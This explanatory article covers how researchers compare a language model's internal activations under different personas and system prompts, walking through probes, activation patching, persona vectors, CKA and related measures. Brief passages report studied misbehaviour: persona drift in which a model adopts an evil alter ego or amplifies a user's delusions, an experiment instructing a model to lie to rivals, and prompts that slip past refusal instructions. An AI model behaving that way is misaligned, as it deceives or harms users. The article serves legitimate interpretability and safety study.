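# Measuring how similar a language model's activations are under different personas and prompts

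## What conditioned activations are and why they are compared

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through a series of calculations whose intermediate results are vectors, or ordered lists of numbers. An activation is one of these vectors, computed for one token at one place in the network.

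Developers who build a product on a language model usually put a system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt contains instructions that set the model's tone, rules or character, and researchers call such a character a persona. A conditioned activation is an activation recorded while a particular persona or system prompt is in the context.

Suppose a user asks a language model "Why is the sky blue?" three times, once with no system prompt, once under "You are a kindergarten teacher", and once under "You are a physics professor". The replies will differ noticeably. The teacher might describe sunlight bouncing around in the air, and the professor might describe Rayleigh scattering. But the replies alone don't show where in the network the difference arose or how much of the computation it affected. Conditioned activations, the model's internal values under each prompt, allow a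 more direct comparison. The question and the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) are the same in all three runs, so any difference between the activations for the word "blue" must come from the text before the question. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used this design on a larger scale, running the same 100 questions with no system prompt and under 20 system prompts, including one for a kindergarten teacher.

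### One token through a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks, also called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model from Meta that turns up often in this research, has 32 of them. When the token "blue" enters the model, a fixed table supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for it, its embedding. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds. Each block makes two additions, which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write in essentially this form:

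h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the block, h′ is the stream after the first addition, and "next h" is what the following block receives. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network inside the block. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each calculation.

In an invented stream of only two numbers, h might be (10, 2). If the attention output is (1, −1), adding it to h gives an h′ of (11, 1). If the MLP output is then (0, 3), adding it to h′ gives (11, 4), which the next block receives. Neither step overwrites the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the idea of the residual stream, describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

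Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The MLP works on each position separately, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of lecture notes, point out. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, 32 per block in Llama 3.1 8B. For the token "blue", each head does the following:

1. It computes a short vector, the value vector, for "blue" and for every token before it.
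2. It gives each of those tokens a weight. The weights are positive and add up to one.
3. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights.

The sum is the head output, a vector of 128 numbers in this model. A matrix called the output projection then turns the 32 head outputs into one vector of 4,096 numbers, the attention output. Elhage and colleagues show that projecting each head output separately and adding the results gives the same vector, so researchers can study a single head in isolation.

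A token's activations can depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. This restriction is called causal masking, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it for readers with no machine-learning background. The system prompt comes first, so it can affect the activations for every token of the question. The activations for words in the system prompt, such as "kindergarten teacher", are the same whatever the user goes on to ask.

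A persona affects the activations for "blue" through attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token starts from the same embedding in all three runs. The first difference appears in the attention output of the first block, where some heads mix in vectors from the system prompt. In the invented example, the attention block might add (−1, 1) under the teacher prompt instead of the (1, −1) it added with no prompt. Then h′ is (9, 3) instead of (11, 1), so the MLP gets a different input and will usually produce a different output. Every later block starts from a stream that already carries the change.

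Some of the newest models don't follow the two equations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes a widened residual stream. According to Raschka, who writes explanatory notes on model architectures, this stream has four parallel vectors per token, each of 7,168 numbers in the larger version, and learned weights mix them from layer to layer. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead connects the residual path across layers with learned importance weights. In a model with four streams, a researcher who wants to record "the residual stream" has to specify which of the vectors, or what combination of them, to use. Researchers have mostly used Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models for persona comparisons, and those models keep the single stream.

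### What researchers want to learn

One reason to compare conditioned activations is to find out how deeply a prompt changes a model's processing. Usama and Chang describe three possibilities: a system prompt might alter only the first and last two or three layers, every layer about equally, or particular layers depending on the kind of instruction. They connect this question to safety. A cleverly worded message may get around an instruction such as "refuse dangerous requests" more easily if the instruction affects only the first and last layers than if it changes the processing in the middle ones.

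Other researchers want to know whether personas are distinct inside the model. Social scientists and companies now use language models to stand in for survey respondents, with prompts that assign an age, a religion or a political party. When the simulated respondents all answer alike, the model may not distinguish the groups internally, or it may distinguish them but not use the distinction when it answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compares how demographic groups are arranged inside a model with how real groups' answers differ in Pew surveys, to separate these two cases.

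Another worry is that a model will slip out of its usual character without being told to. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers train a model further to behave as a helpful assistant, and this becomes its default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "persona drift" for a model's slipping into harmful or bizarre behaviour that doesn't fit that default. Anthropic, the AI company where three of the paper's authors work, gives the examples of a model that takes on an evil alter ego and one that amplifies a user's delusions. A researcher who has recorded the activations that go with ordinary assistant behaviour can check, turn by turn, how far the activations in a conversation have moved from them. Drift can happen without a system prompt, because the earlier turns of the conversation also condition the activations.

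Researchers also compare activations to check whether monitoring tools work across personas. Some safety tools use a model's activations to flag false or harmful statements, and developers usually fit these tools on examples without a persona. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) tests whether such detectors still classify statements the same way once the model has adopted a political persona. If personas rearrange the activations, a detector could score the same claim as false under the default assistant and true under another character.

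### From an array of activations to a few numbers

All of these projects start with the same kind of data. Suppose a researcher runs 100 questions of about 20 tokens each through Llama 3.1 8B under each of the three example prompts, and saves the residual stream for each question token after every block. The result is an array with five axes.

| Axis | What it ranges over | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | No system prompt, kindergarten teacher, physics professor | 3 |
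| Question | "Why is the sky blue?" and 99 others | 100 |
| Token | Positions within the question | about 20 |
| Layer | Blocks of the model | 32 |
| Dimension | Entries of the residual stream | 4,096 |

That is about 786 million numbers before the model generates a reply. Attention outputs and MLP outputs are vectors of the same length, so saving them too would triple the total.

Nobody can interpret the array directly, so every study reduces it. A typical reduction keeps only the last token of each question at layer 16, then averages over the 100 questions. This leaves three vectors of 4,096 numbers, one per prompt. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, then gives one value for each pair, reducing the original 786 million numbers to three. Keeping a different token or layer from the same array would give three different values that are also correct. The five choices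 made in the reduction are therefore part of the result.

Studies differ in which tokens they take activations from. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which looks in the activations for signs of the capabilities a query requires, uses only the final token of the prompt, because causal masking lets that token draw on the entire query before the reply begins. The result is an array indexed by question, layer and dimension. Lu and colleagues let the model answer first. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and combined them with 240 questions, which gives 1,200 replies per role. They then discarded replies that did not express the role and averaged the activations over all tokens in the remaining replies. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also average over reply tokens and then over questions, which gives one vector per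 persona per layer.

Researchers usually record activations from the residual stream, but they can also use the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. For Mistral-7B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B, Robbani counts 1,089 places to record a vector for a single token: 33 points along the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP outputs.

Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and adjust the weights that act on it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single entry of an activation vector therefore has no guaranteed meaning of its own, so researchers usually compare whole vectors or sets of them. Cosine similarity compares two vectors. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the main measure in Usama and Chang's work, compares two sets of activations and scores from 0 to 1 how similarly they arrange the same items.

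Studies differ in which layers they use. Usama and Chang compute their measure at every layer, and Kozlowski and colleagues save activations from every fourth layer. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of about 2,000 personas, uses a single layer per model, chosen from layers 12 to 20.

The meaning of a similarity or difference score depends on the baseline, which is the condition a persona is compared with. If the researcher compares the physics professor with no system prompt, the difference includes the effect of having any system prompt, even a bland one. Kozlowski and colleagues guard against this with two neutral conditions, an empty prompt and one that asks for a helpful AI assistant. If the researcher compares the professor with the kindergarten teacher, the difference excludes everything the two personas share, including that both teach.

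The baseline also enters into the persona vector, the mean activation under a persona minus the mean activation under a contrasting or neutral prompt. *PersonaManifold* builds its version from 40 questions per persona. With h(i, j) for the activation under persona i on question j, and h(0, j) for the activation on the same question with no persona, the persona vector at a given layer is

x(i) = average over j of [h(i, j) − h(0, j)].

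Each subtraction uses activations for the same question with and without a persona, so much of the information about the question, such as its topic, cancels out. Mahadik and Skapars instead subtract the mean over all their personas, so each vector represents how a persona differs from the average persona rather than from no persona.

### Linear probes and activation patching

Researchers regularly use linear probes alongside similarity measures. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the active persona, from an activation. It multiplies each of the activation's 4,096 numbers by a separate weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total is above or below a threshold. In the running example, a researcher could fit the weights on 80 of the 100 questions, using the activations under both the teacher and the professor prompt, and then test the probe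 on the remaining 20. Guessing would be right half the time, so a probe that does much better has found a difference between the two personas that carries over to new questions. It can do this even when the two sets of activations look very similar overall, because fitting can put all the weight on the few directions in which they differ.

Researchers prefer linear probes to more powerful classifiers partly because a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use, according to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Using a linear probe reduces that risk but does not remove it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network. A probe may be able to identify the persona perfectly from the activations for "blue" even if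 the persona does not influence the reply through those activations.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether activations influence a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method: researchers overwrite some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observe how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that one activation was enough to carry the difference between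 the two prompts.

The same procedure works for personas. The researcher saves the activation for "blue" at layer 16 under the professor prompt, then runs the same question under the teacher prompt, replacing the original activation with the saved one, and checks whether words such as "scattering" become more probable in the reply. If they do, the swapped activation carried information about the professor that later layers used. If the reply keeps its kindergarten wording, the information that distinguishes the two personas reaches the output through other tokens or other layers.

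## Making activations comparable: prompts, tokens and averaging

In the sky example, any difference in the activations for "blue" must come from the text before the question. The persona may not fully explain that difference, because the prompt's length, wording and place in the conversation format can each change the activations too. Researchers deal with this partly through how they write the prompts and partly through which tokens they take activations from.

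### What has to stay the same

Suppose the professor prompt is 60 tokens long and the teacher prompt is 10. Every token of the question is then 50 places later in the professor run, and each attention head spreads its weights, which add up to one, over 50 more tokens. Both changes could affect the activation for "blue" even if the extra tokens had nothing to do with the persona. *StateSwap* (2026), which compares two kinds of instruction for multiple-choice questions, avoids the problem by giving all instructions the same token length. It takes the activations from a marker token after the question, which then has the same position in every run.

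Trained models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token of the prompt, so two prompts can produce different activations just because they open with different tokens. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, puts the same token in front of both prompts to remove this source of difference.

Conversation formats differ between models too. Gemma 2's format has no place for a system prompt, so in one experiment in *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) put a long persona document at the start of the user's message. Gemma's replies showed fewer of the persona's traits with the document than without it, and Vasilenko treated the Gemma results as uninterpretable.

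### Which tokens to read

Many studies use the activation at the last prompt token. In a chat model, this token is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it is the same in every run. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses it because there is no reply yet that could influence the activation. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, recorded activations at the last prompt token, at the first generated token and averaged over all generated tokens, but used the last prompt token in all their experiments for the same reason.

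The drawback of this position is that the activation partly reflects the first word the model is about to choose. If the teacher persona tends to open with "Great" and the professor with "The", part of the measured difference comes from those opening words. The activation also depends on the question, so researchers average over many questions.

Another option is to average over all tokens of the shared question. The text is again identical in every run, and the result reflects how the persona changes the model's processing of the question. But because of causal masking, the activation for "Why" cannot depend on the later word "sky". The average therefore mixes activations that can reflect the whole question with ones that can reflect almost none of it.

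Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared several ways of averaging activations. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in each of 1,024 image captions, then used CKA to check whether its activations arranged the captions as an image model arranges the pictures. Averaging the prompt tokens did no better than using the best single token near the end of the prompt. Averaging 128 generated tokens did better than using any one of them, and generated tokens scored 0.410 against 0.184 for prompt tokens. The benefit of averaging disappeared when they shuffled the captions and images, so noise reduction alone cannot explain it. The experiment tested caption content, not personas, but it suggests that the information in a reply is spread over many tokens.

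That is a reason to average over the model's own response, as Lu and colleagues do. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of persona vectors in writing and grading short answers, computes prompt averages, last-token vectors and response averages, and uses the response averages. But different personas write different words, so the professor's average includes activations for "Rayleigh" while the teacher's includes activations for "bouncing". Even a model with no persona would produce different averages if given those two replies as input. Xiang points out that a difference between personas' averages may therefore reflect information retained from the prompt or only the difference in text.

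Xiang measured how quickly a prompt's effect on later activations fades. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same human-written passage and tracked the size of the difference between the two residual streams along that passage. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt, with an exponent of about 0.55 to 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, the difference 1,000 tokens after the prompt is about a sixteenth of the difference 10 tokens after it. The models were small, and the prompts were ordinary sentences instead of personas. If the effect of persona prompts fades in the same way, the system prompt has little direct effect on activations at most tokens of a long reply, and the reply's own wording accounts for much of the difference between two response averages.

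Some researchers instead read activations from generated tokens at chosen positions. Counting positions from the start of the reply is risky because the twentieth token could belong to the preamble under one persona and to the answer under another. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's replies typically moved from a generic preamble to repeating the prompt, then to recalling facts, and finally to describing the specific scene. Their CKA score changed from phase to phase.

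*Many Are My Names* (2026) selects three kinds of token: the five that separate the user's turn from the model's, every "you" in the user's message, and every "I" in the reply. Comparing one "I" with another keeps the word constant, but the text before it still differs, and a persona that rarely says "I" provides few samples.

### The Assistant Axis recipe

Lu and colleagues took response averages from three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure had five steps:

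1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, they drew up the 275 roles, the five system prompts for each and the 240 shared questions. The roles include human ones such as gamer and non-human ones such as hive. Different characters should answer the questions differently, for example "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
2. For the default assistant, they collected 1,200 replies to the same questions, as many as for each role. They used four plain system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and one condition with no system prompt.
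3. A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each reply played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. A reply counted as "somewhat" if the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. Lu and colleagues discarded the "not at all" replies and kept the other two groups apart, so one role could produce two vectors. They required at least ten replies.
4. They averaged the residual stream over all response tokens, at a middle layer. This produced 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.
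5. They subtracted the mean of all role vectors, a step called centring, which removes what the roles have in common. Then they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

A few directions captured most of the variation between roles. Reaching 70% took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other.

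The default assistant lies almost at the evaluator end of this component. If each component is scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default is 0.03 from the nearer end on this one and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine of the top ten. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the mean default activation minus the mean of the fully role-playing vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in every model.

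Using the same questions for every persona should largely cancel out the effect of topic, but the filtering in step 3 weakens this somewhat. A vector based on ten replies covers at most ten of the 240 questions, so it may partly reflect the choice of questions. This matters because the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across 18,777 replies from ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

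Lu and colleagues also fed the Gemma replies to the base version of Gemma, which has not had the training that turns a model into an assistant. For every role, the two versions' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This result and the close match between the two models' components suggested to them that the persona directions already exist before assistant training. But both versions read the same text, so their vectors would also match if they mostly reflected how the replies were worded.

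### Separating the persona from the task

The effect of a persona may depend on what the user asks for. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, separates the two with four prompts. The first combines a neutral persona, "a thoughtful person", with a neutral task, giving advice on a difficult decision. The second changes only the persona, for example to Yoda. The third changes only the task, for example to writing a haiku about Monday mornings. The fourth changes both. With h for the activation at a given layer and token, Xu defines:

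persona effect = h(persona, neutral task) − h(neutral persona, neutral task)

task effect = h(neutral persona, task) − h(neutral persona, neutral task)

joint effect = h(persona, task) − h(neutral persona, neutral task)

interaction = joint effect − persona effect − task effect

Suppose the stream had only two numbers. The neutral prompt might give (10, 2), Yoda alone (9, 3), the haiku alone (12, 2) and Yoda's haiku (11, 4). The persona effect is then (−1, 1) and the task effect is (2, 0). Adding both to the neutral activation predicts (11, 3). The actual value is (11, 4), so the interaction is (0, 1).

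To test whether the interaction matters, Xu replaced the actual activation with the additive prediction at one layer and one token, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, and Xu treats values below about 0.1 as essentially no change. The table gives the medians for Gemma 2 2B over 12 combinations of persona and task.

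| Token | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second generated token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

Addition therefore works well in the early and middle layers, but it stops working well at an earlier layer for the last prompt token than for the generated tokens. The pattern was similar in two small Qwen models and in a larger set of 48 combinations with personas several sentences long.

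The low values in early layers are weaker evidence than they look, because later layers can still read the persona text through attention and compensate for an error at one token. Another of Xu's tests shows how much they can compensate. Xu had the model write 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations and looked for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. Such words appeared in 16 of the 24 unaltered replies, in 14 after Xu substituted the additive prediction at layer 14, and in only 1 when Xu deleted the persona from the prompt. They still appeared in 15 when Xu kept the persona text but subtracted the persona effect at that one position, so the replies evidently did not depend on the persona information stored there.

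Xu also tried replacing the persona text with the stored vector. Without the text, the model's predictions differed from those it made with the text by a KL divergence of 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at the last prompt token reduced this only to 2.84, and inserting additive predictions at several layers at once gave between 2.81 and 3.04. Even the exact activation from the persona run reduced it only to 2.64. Attention heads keep attending to the persona text as the model writes, and one vector cannot supply the information they get from it. An activation from the last prompt token therefore describes the persona's contribution to the next step, but only part of its influence on the whole reply.

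### Matched documents

Vasilenko used paraphrases and matched controls to test whether activations reflect an agent's identity or just the form of the document that describes it. The original document, 609 words long and mostly in Russian, sets out the character, priorities and memory of an AI agent called YAR. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of it by hand. The seven controls had the same format and a token count within 15% of the original's, but described different agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach. Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the activations over all of the document's tokens.

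At layer 24, the YAR documents had an average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) of 0.0070 from one another and 0.0221 from the other agents' documents. Vasilenko then wrote three more control documents with the same section headings and commands as the YAR document. Their distance from the YAR group was 0.0182, so format accounted for about a quarter of the gap. In Gemma 2 9B at the same layer, matching the format made almost no difference.

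Vasilenko also tested an 88-word summary of the YAR document. Its distance from the centre of the YAR group at layer 24 was 0.069, about ten times the typical distance between paraphrases. This was still close for a text of its length, since 30 random excerpts of the same length from the original document had an average distance of 0.359. Short texts tend to be far from the group, so the summary's distance alone doesn't show that it fails to convey the identity.

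The paraphrases of the YAR document clustered together, and so did seven paraphrases of a financial analyst's document, which had an average distance of 0.0084. Vasilenko concludes that paraphrases of any coherent document probably cluster. The YAR cluster was slightly tighter, but length could explain the difference, because the analyst's document had only 146 words and averages over fewer tokens tend to vary more.

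Vasilenko found an effect when averaging over whole documents, but not when using only the last token of each. At the last token, the YAR documents were about as far from one another as from the other agents' documents (0.234 against 0.238 at layer 8). No question followed the documents, so the model was not about to answer at that token, and the result is not evidence against using the last prompt token when every prompt ends with the same question. The whole-document averages are also limited, because they show how the model represents a description of an agent, which may differ from how the description changes its handling of a user's question.

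### Controls for a persona comparison

A comparison of personas needs several wordings of each one, because a single wording is only one sample. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared formal with casual style across four subject areas. An early version used the same pair of style prompts in every area, which was partly why the style directions looked nearly identical across areas. Nadaf switched to 12 pairs. Differences between paraphrases also provide a noise floor. If two wordings of "physics professor" differ as much as the professor and teacher personas do, the comparison is not evidence of a persona effect.

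The neutral prompt should have the same number of tokens as the persona prompt, so that the difference between their activations does not include the effect of extra length. Exact matching is not always practical, and Nadaf matched the persona wordings in length and recorded the remaining gap so that readers could take it into account.

Researchers can feed the model identical text under each persona, a technique called teacher forcing, so that differences in wording don't affect the averages. Nadaf generated each response once under a neutral prompt. The model then read it twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless writer and once after one describing a cautious writer. A check of the token identifiers confirmed that the two texts were the same. In the sky example, the researcher would place the same neutral explanation of scattering after both the teacher prompt and the professor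 prompt. The drawback is that neither persona would have written quite that text. Nadaf also notes that a difference found this way shows that the model encodes who is supposed to be speaking, but not that it would act on that information.

A study that relates activations to behaviour needs to measure them on separate sets of questions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* uses the similarity between prompts to predict when a behaviour learned in fine-tuning will reappear. It computes similarity on one set of questions and measures behaviour on another. With a single set, the content of particular questions could affect both measurements and create a correlation between them.

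A linear probe should also stay the same across prompts. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit (0 or 1) and instructed it to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit on the conversations with allies and tested it on those with rivals, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With a new probe for each of 14 wordings of the instruction, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings reversed the model's internal record of the truth. A single probe fitted on a fifteenth wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14, so most of the apparent effect of wording came from refitting the probe.

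## The similarity measures and what each one ignores

Once the prompts, tokens and layer are fixed, each persona has a table of activations with one row per question and one column per dimension. "Similarity" between two of these tables can mean that the two personas' activations are close together, or that both personas arrange the questions in the same way, for instance with "Why is the sky blue?" close to "Why is the sea salty?" and far from "How do I boil an egg?". Two personas can be similar in one sense but not the other, because a persona can move every activation a long way without changing the arrangement, or change the arrangement without moving the average activation.

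### How far apart two personas are

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, a and b:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is a · b / (|a| |b|), where the dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. It runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for the same direction. Doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the score, so cosine similarity doesn't detect the difference when a persona only makes the activation vector longer or shorter.

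Euclidean distance, |a − b|, depends on the lengths of a and b as well as their directions. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so a distance of 12 means little until the researcher knows how far apart activations at that layer usually are. Adding the same vector to both a and b doesn't change the Euclidean distance, but it does change the cosine.

Both measures need only one vector per persona, so they work even with a single question. With many questions, the researcher can either average the activations and compare the two means, or compare the activations for each question and average the scores. Averaging the activations first hides differences that cancel out across questions.

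The persona vector, v, is the persona's mean activation minus the baseline's. The two means can come from different numbers of activations. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used this method for 385 character traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, each with two opposite poles, such as joyful and miserable. They collected up to 150 replies per pole and kept only those that a judge model rated as clearly expressing that pole. The trait vector is the mean activation over the remaining replies at one pole minus the mean at the other.

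The cosine between two persona vectors shows whether two personas move the activations in the same direction from the baseline. It doesn't depend on how far each one moves them, so a mild and an extreme version of the same character can have a cosine of 1.

### Whether two personas arrange the questions alike

The measures of arrangement need the whole table for each persona, with the same questions in the same order. The researcher usually centres the columns first, subtracting each column's mean over the questions separately for each persona.

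The most common of them is CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Its usual linear form takes four steps:

1. Centre the columns of both tables.
2. For each persona, take the dot product between every pair of questions. With 100 questions this gives a 100 × 100 table.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two personas' tables and add up the products.
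4. Do the same for each table with itself, and divide the total from step 3 by the square root of the product of these two totals.

The total in step 3, divided by (n − 1)² for n questions, is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. With X and Y for the centred activation tables and ‖ ‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries, an equivalent formula is

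linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CKA as the cosine between the two dot-product tables and notes that centring removes mean offsets. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another similarity function, called a kernel. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the two kernels they tried, and most later work uses the linear kernel, which is the dot product.

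Orthogonal Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one table as close as possible to the other, and measures what remains:

Procrustes distance² = minimum over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖²

RSA builds a dissimilarity matrix for each persona, containing the distance between every pair of questions, and then correlates the two matrices. Researchers often use Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less information. For each question, it finds the k closest other questions under each persona and measures what share of them the two personas have in common.

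A measure is invariant to a change if the change never affects the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the invariances of more than 30 measures. The table gives the invariances of the measures above. Its entries apply when Procrustes centres the columns of each table of activations and then scales the table to a total length of one, and when RSA and neighbour overlap use Euclidean distances.

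| Measure | Range | What it ignores | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | Length of either vector | One vector per persona |
| Euclidean distance | 0 upwards | Adding the same vector to both | One vector per persona |
| Cosine between persona vectors | −1 to 1 | How far each persona moves the activations | Means for two personas and a baseline |
| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either table | Same questions under both personas |
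| Procrustes distance² | 0 to 2 | The same | The same |
| RSA (Spearman) | −1 to 1 | The same, and any stretching that keeps the order of the distances | The same |
| Neighbour overlap | 0 to 1 | Anything that keeps each question's k nearest neighbours | The same, and a choice of k |

Some older measures ignore still more. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the dimensions in each table, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across questions. It is invariant to every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and shrink others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between any two tables whose rows are linearly independent. Rows can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many dimensions as questions. With 100 questions and 4,096 dimensions,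 they normally would be, so CCA would give every persona the same score.

### Four questions in two dimensions

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose each activation has two numbers. With no persona, the activations for the four questions form a rectangle whose long sides run from the science questions to the cooking questions. The first persona adds (−4, 2) to every activation. The second rotates the rectangle 90 degrees around its centre. The third swaps the activations for the sea and egg questions.

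| Question | No persona | Shift | Rotation | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | (6, 4) | (2, 6) | (3, 5) | (6, 4) |
| Why is the sea salty? | (6, 2) | (2, 4) | (5, 5) | (2, 4) |
| How do I boil an egg? | (2, 4) | (−2, 6) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) |
| How do I bake bread? | (2, 2) | (−2, 4) | (5, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |

Comparing each persona with the no-persona condition gives these scores:

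| Measure | Shift | Rotation | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between mean activations | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the persona vector | 4.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine per question, averaged | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Procrustes distance² | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RSA, cosine distances without centring | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.43 |

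For the shift, the means are (4, 3) and (0, 5). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so the cosine is 15/25, or 0.60. To compute CKA, the researcher first subtracts each column's mean from that column. In both conditions, the sky question becomes (2, 1), the sea question becomes (2, −1), and so on. The two centred tables are identical, so linear CKA is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 if the persona added a much larger shift, such as (−4000, 2000).

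The rearrangement gives the opposite result. The mean stays at (4, 3), so the persona vector is zero and the cosine between the means is 1. But the centred dot product between the sky and sea questions changes from 3 to −3, and the one between sky and egg changes from −3 to 3. The total in step 3 of the CKA recipe is 128, and the total for each table with itself is 272, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

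The means and the arrangement measures in the upper rows don't detect the rotation. Only the question-by-question cosine does, but it falls below 1 for all three personas, so it doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

The last row of the table shows that RSA depends on the distance measure it uses, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. Cosine distance measures the angle between two questions as seen from the origin, so moving the whole rectangle changes those angles even though its shape stays the same. In this example, the only persona that rearranges the questions relative to one another gets the highest score. Centring the activations first would bring the scores for the shift and the rotation back to 1.

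Cosines between persona vectors compare the directions in which personas shift the activations. In the example, suppose the shifting persona is the kindergarten teacher, and a physics professor prompt instead adds (2, 4) to the activations for every question. The professor's mean is then (6, 7), and its cosine with the teacher's mean is 0.76. The two persona vectors, (−4, 2) and (2, 4), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. CKA between the teacher and the professor is 1.

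### CKA cannot see a persona vector

The pattern in the example holds in general. The activation for any question can be split into three parts:

h(persona, question) = h(baseline, question) + v + r(question)

Here v is the persona vector, and r is the rest of the persona's effect on the activation for that particular question. Because v is the average difference, r averages to zero over the questions. The average squared Euclidean distance between the two conditions is therefore exactly |v|² plus the average of |r|². In the example, this is 20 + 0 for the shift and 0 + 10 for each of the other two personas.

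Column centring removes v, so a CKA score depends only on the baseline activations and r. If a persona has the same effect on every question, CKA is 1 however strong the effect. Two system prompts can therefore have a high CKA score even when the persona vector is very long, which matters for reading Usama and Chang's CKA results. This case seems realistic, because Xu found that persona and task effects are nearly additive in the early and middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. If persona effects are also nearly additive across ordinary questions, CKA will stay close to 1 in those layers.

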